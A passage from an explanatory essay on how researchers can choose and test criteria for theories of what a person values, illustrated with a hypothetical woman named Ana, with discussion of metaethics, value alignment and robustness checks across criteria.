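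For Ana, the researchers would say that she puts her career first if her values are whatever best predicts her choices, and her family first if they are what she endorses today, with a similar statement for each of the other two criteria. All four statements can be true together. Johnson's thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), similarly recommends that tests of AI systems report the distribution of answers instead of a single verdict. It describes how LaMDA, an early Google language model, gave different answers to a question about family when Johnson changed the wording slightly, for example by replacing "important" with "unimportant".

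Alexandrova objects that nobody can report results for every definition of well-being. Some traditions define it as knowledge of God and others as a meditative state, so scientists who study only three definitions have already judged which ones are plausible. Peters answers that scientists might pick a definition simply because nobody has studied it yet, which is a scientific reason rather than a moral one. That reason works for a single study, but it wouldn't tell an AI company which results to build into an assistant.

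Dung thinks researchers should state their most disputed assumptions as if-clauses, but that they will still need value judgements to decide which alternatives to consider. The alternatives also multiply quickly. Four criteria, three ways of counting minorities and three views about how serious errors are already give 36 versions of every result.

Showing Ana the four answers and letting her choose may well be the most respectful thing to do, but it applies the endorsement criterion again, because it relies on the opinion she holds today. She might choose differently after a month of reflection, and her choice might not match what she does. Reporting several answers lets everyone see the choice, but someone still has to make it.

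### Does a criterion find the answer or define it?

How serious the charges are depends partly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and whether they can be true. Realists hold that some things are worth valuing regardless of what anyone thinks, while constructivists hold that what is worth valuing depends on the outcome of some procedure, such as careful reflection.

Suppose an AI claims that Ana's family really is worth putting first, and Ana agrees after a month of reflection. For a realist, her agreement can only be evidence, and the realist needs some reason to think that reflection leads people towards the truth. A constructivist may say that ideal reflection makes the claim true. Stability under ideal reflection is then a constitutive criterion, and Ana's agreement is a fallible sign of what ideal reflection would produce. The constructivist has to explain why this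 procedure and not another should make claims true, which is a version of Enoch's question, and the explanation will probably include a value judgement.

A theory of what Ana values, as opposed to what is worth valuing, raises a similar question about psychology. How to read the table of conflicting scores depends on the answer:

| View of Ana's values | What the conflicting scores mean | What researchers still have to justify |
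|---|---|---|
| Settled facts about her mind, separate from any test | At most one theory is right, and some of the tests are misleading | Why they trust one test more than another |
| Whatever she would accept after good reflection | Painting is the best guess, if a month was long enough | Why that kind of reflection defines her values |
| Answers that she makes up when someone asks | No theory is right about what she values most | Why an assistant should act on one answer and not another |

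People can combine these views with either position in metaethics. A realist might be sure that family is worth putting first and still think Ana makes up her priorities whenever someone asks.

Alexandrova and Dung both try to stay neutral about metaethics, and realists and constructivists can both follow much of their advice, such as asking scientists to state their assumptions and consult the people they study. But realists and constructivists will disagree about what a theory has achieved when it passes a test, so researchers should say whether they are using a criterion as evidence or as a definition.

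Even a true theory of what people value wouldn't by itself tell an AI what to do. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) argue that purely descriptive premises can't support a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. To get from "Ana puts her family first" to "the assistant ought to help her get home", someone has to add a premise about what assistants ought to do. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reject the premise that machines ought to have our values, which they find self-defeating because people don't themselves want to have all the values they observe in others. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and soon repeated their racist and misogynistic abuse. So researchers make a value judgement when they choose a criterion, and someone makes another when deciding how an AI should use a theory that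 meets it.

### Swapping the criterion

Researchers can find out how much their choice of criterion matters without first settling which one is right. They can list serious theories, including some that the AI rejected, rank them by the main criterion and then by each of the others, and note which pairs of theories stay in the same order every time. Similarly, one of the rules Alexandrova proposes for mixed claims is to check whether the value assumptions hold up across people's disagreements.

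None of Ana's four theories beats another on every criterion, because each scores highest on a different one. But suppose the AI had also considered the theory that she values status most, and it scored 50 for prediction, 20 for endorsement, 25 for stability and 20 for convergence. It would score below the other four on every criterion, so people who disagree about the criteria could still agree to rank it last.

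Researchers can change the other choices too. In the town with a minority of 100, theory X does better when researchers average over everyone, but theory Y does better when they look at the group each theory describes worst. A report with only the average would leave out the second result. Researchers can also recalculate the threshold using different assumptions about how bad each mistake would be. If 75% confidence is enough for a reminder but not for turning down a promotion, they can recommend the reminder and leave the decision about the promotion to Ana.

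A ranking that survives every swap could still be wrong, because all the criteria may share an assumption. The four columns in Ana's table all rely on what she does, says or feels, so they would be little use for a newborn baby, and none of them takes into account what her son wants from her. Swapping columns would never reveal this. Researchers could look for such gaps by asking people who object to the whole list to propose a criterion. They should ask before anyone has seen the scores, because afterwards people could propose whichever criterion makes their favourite theory win.
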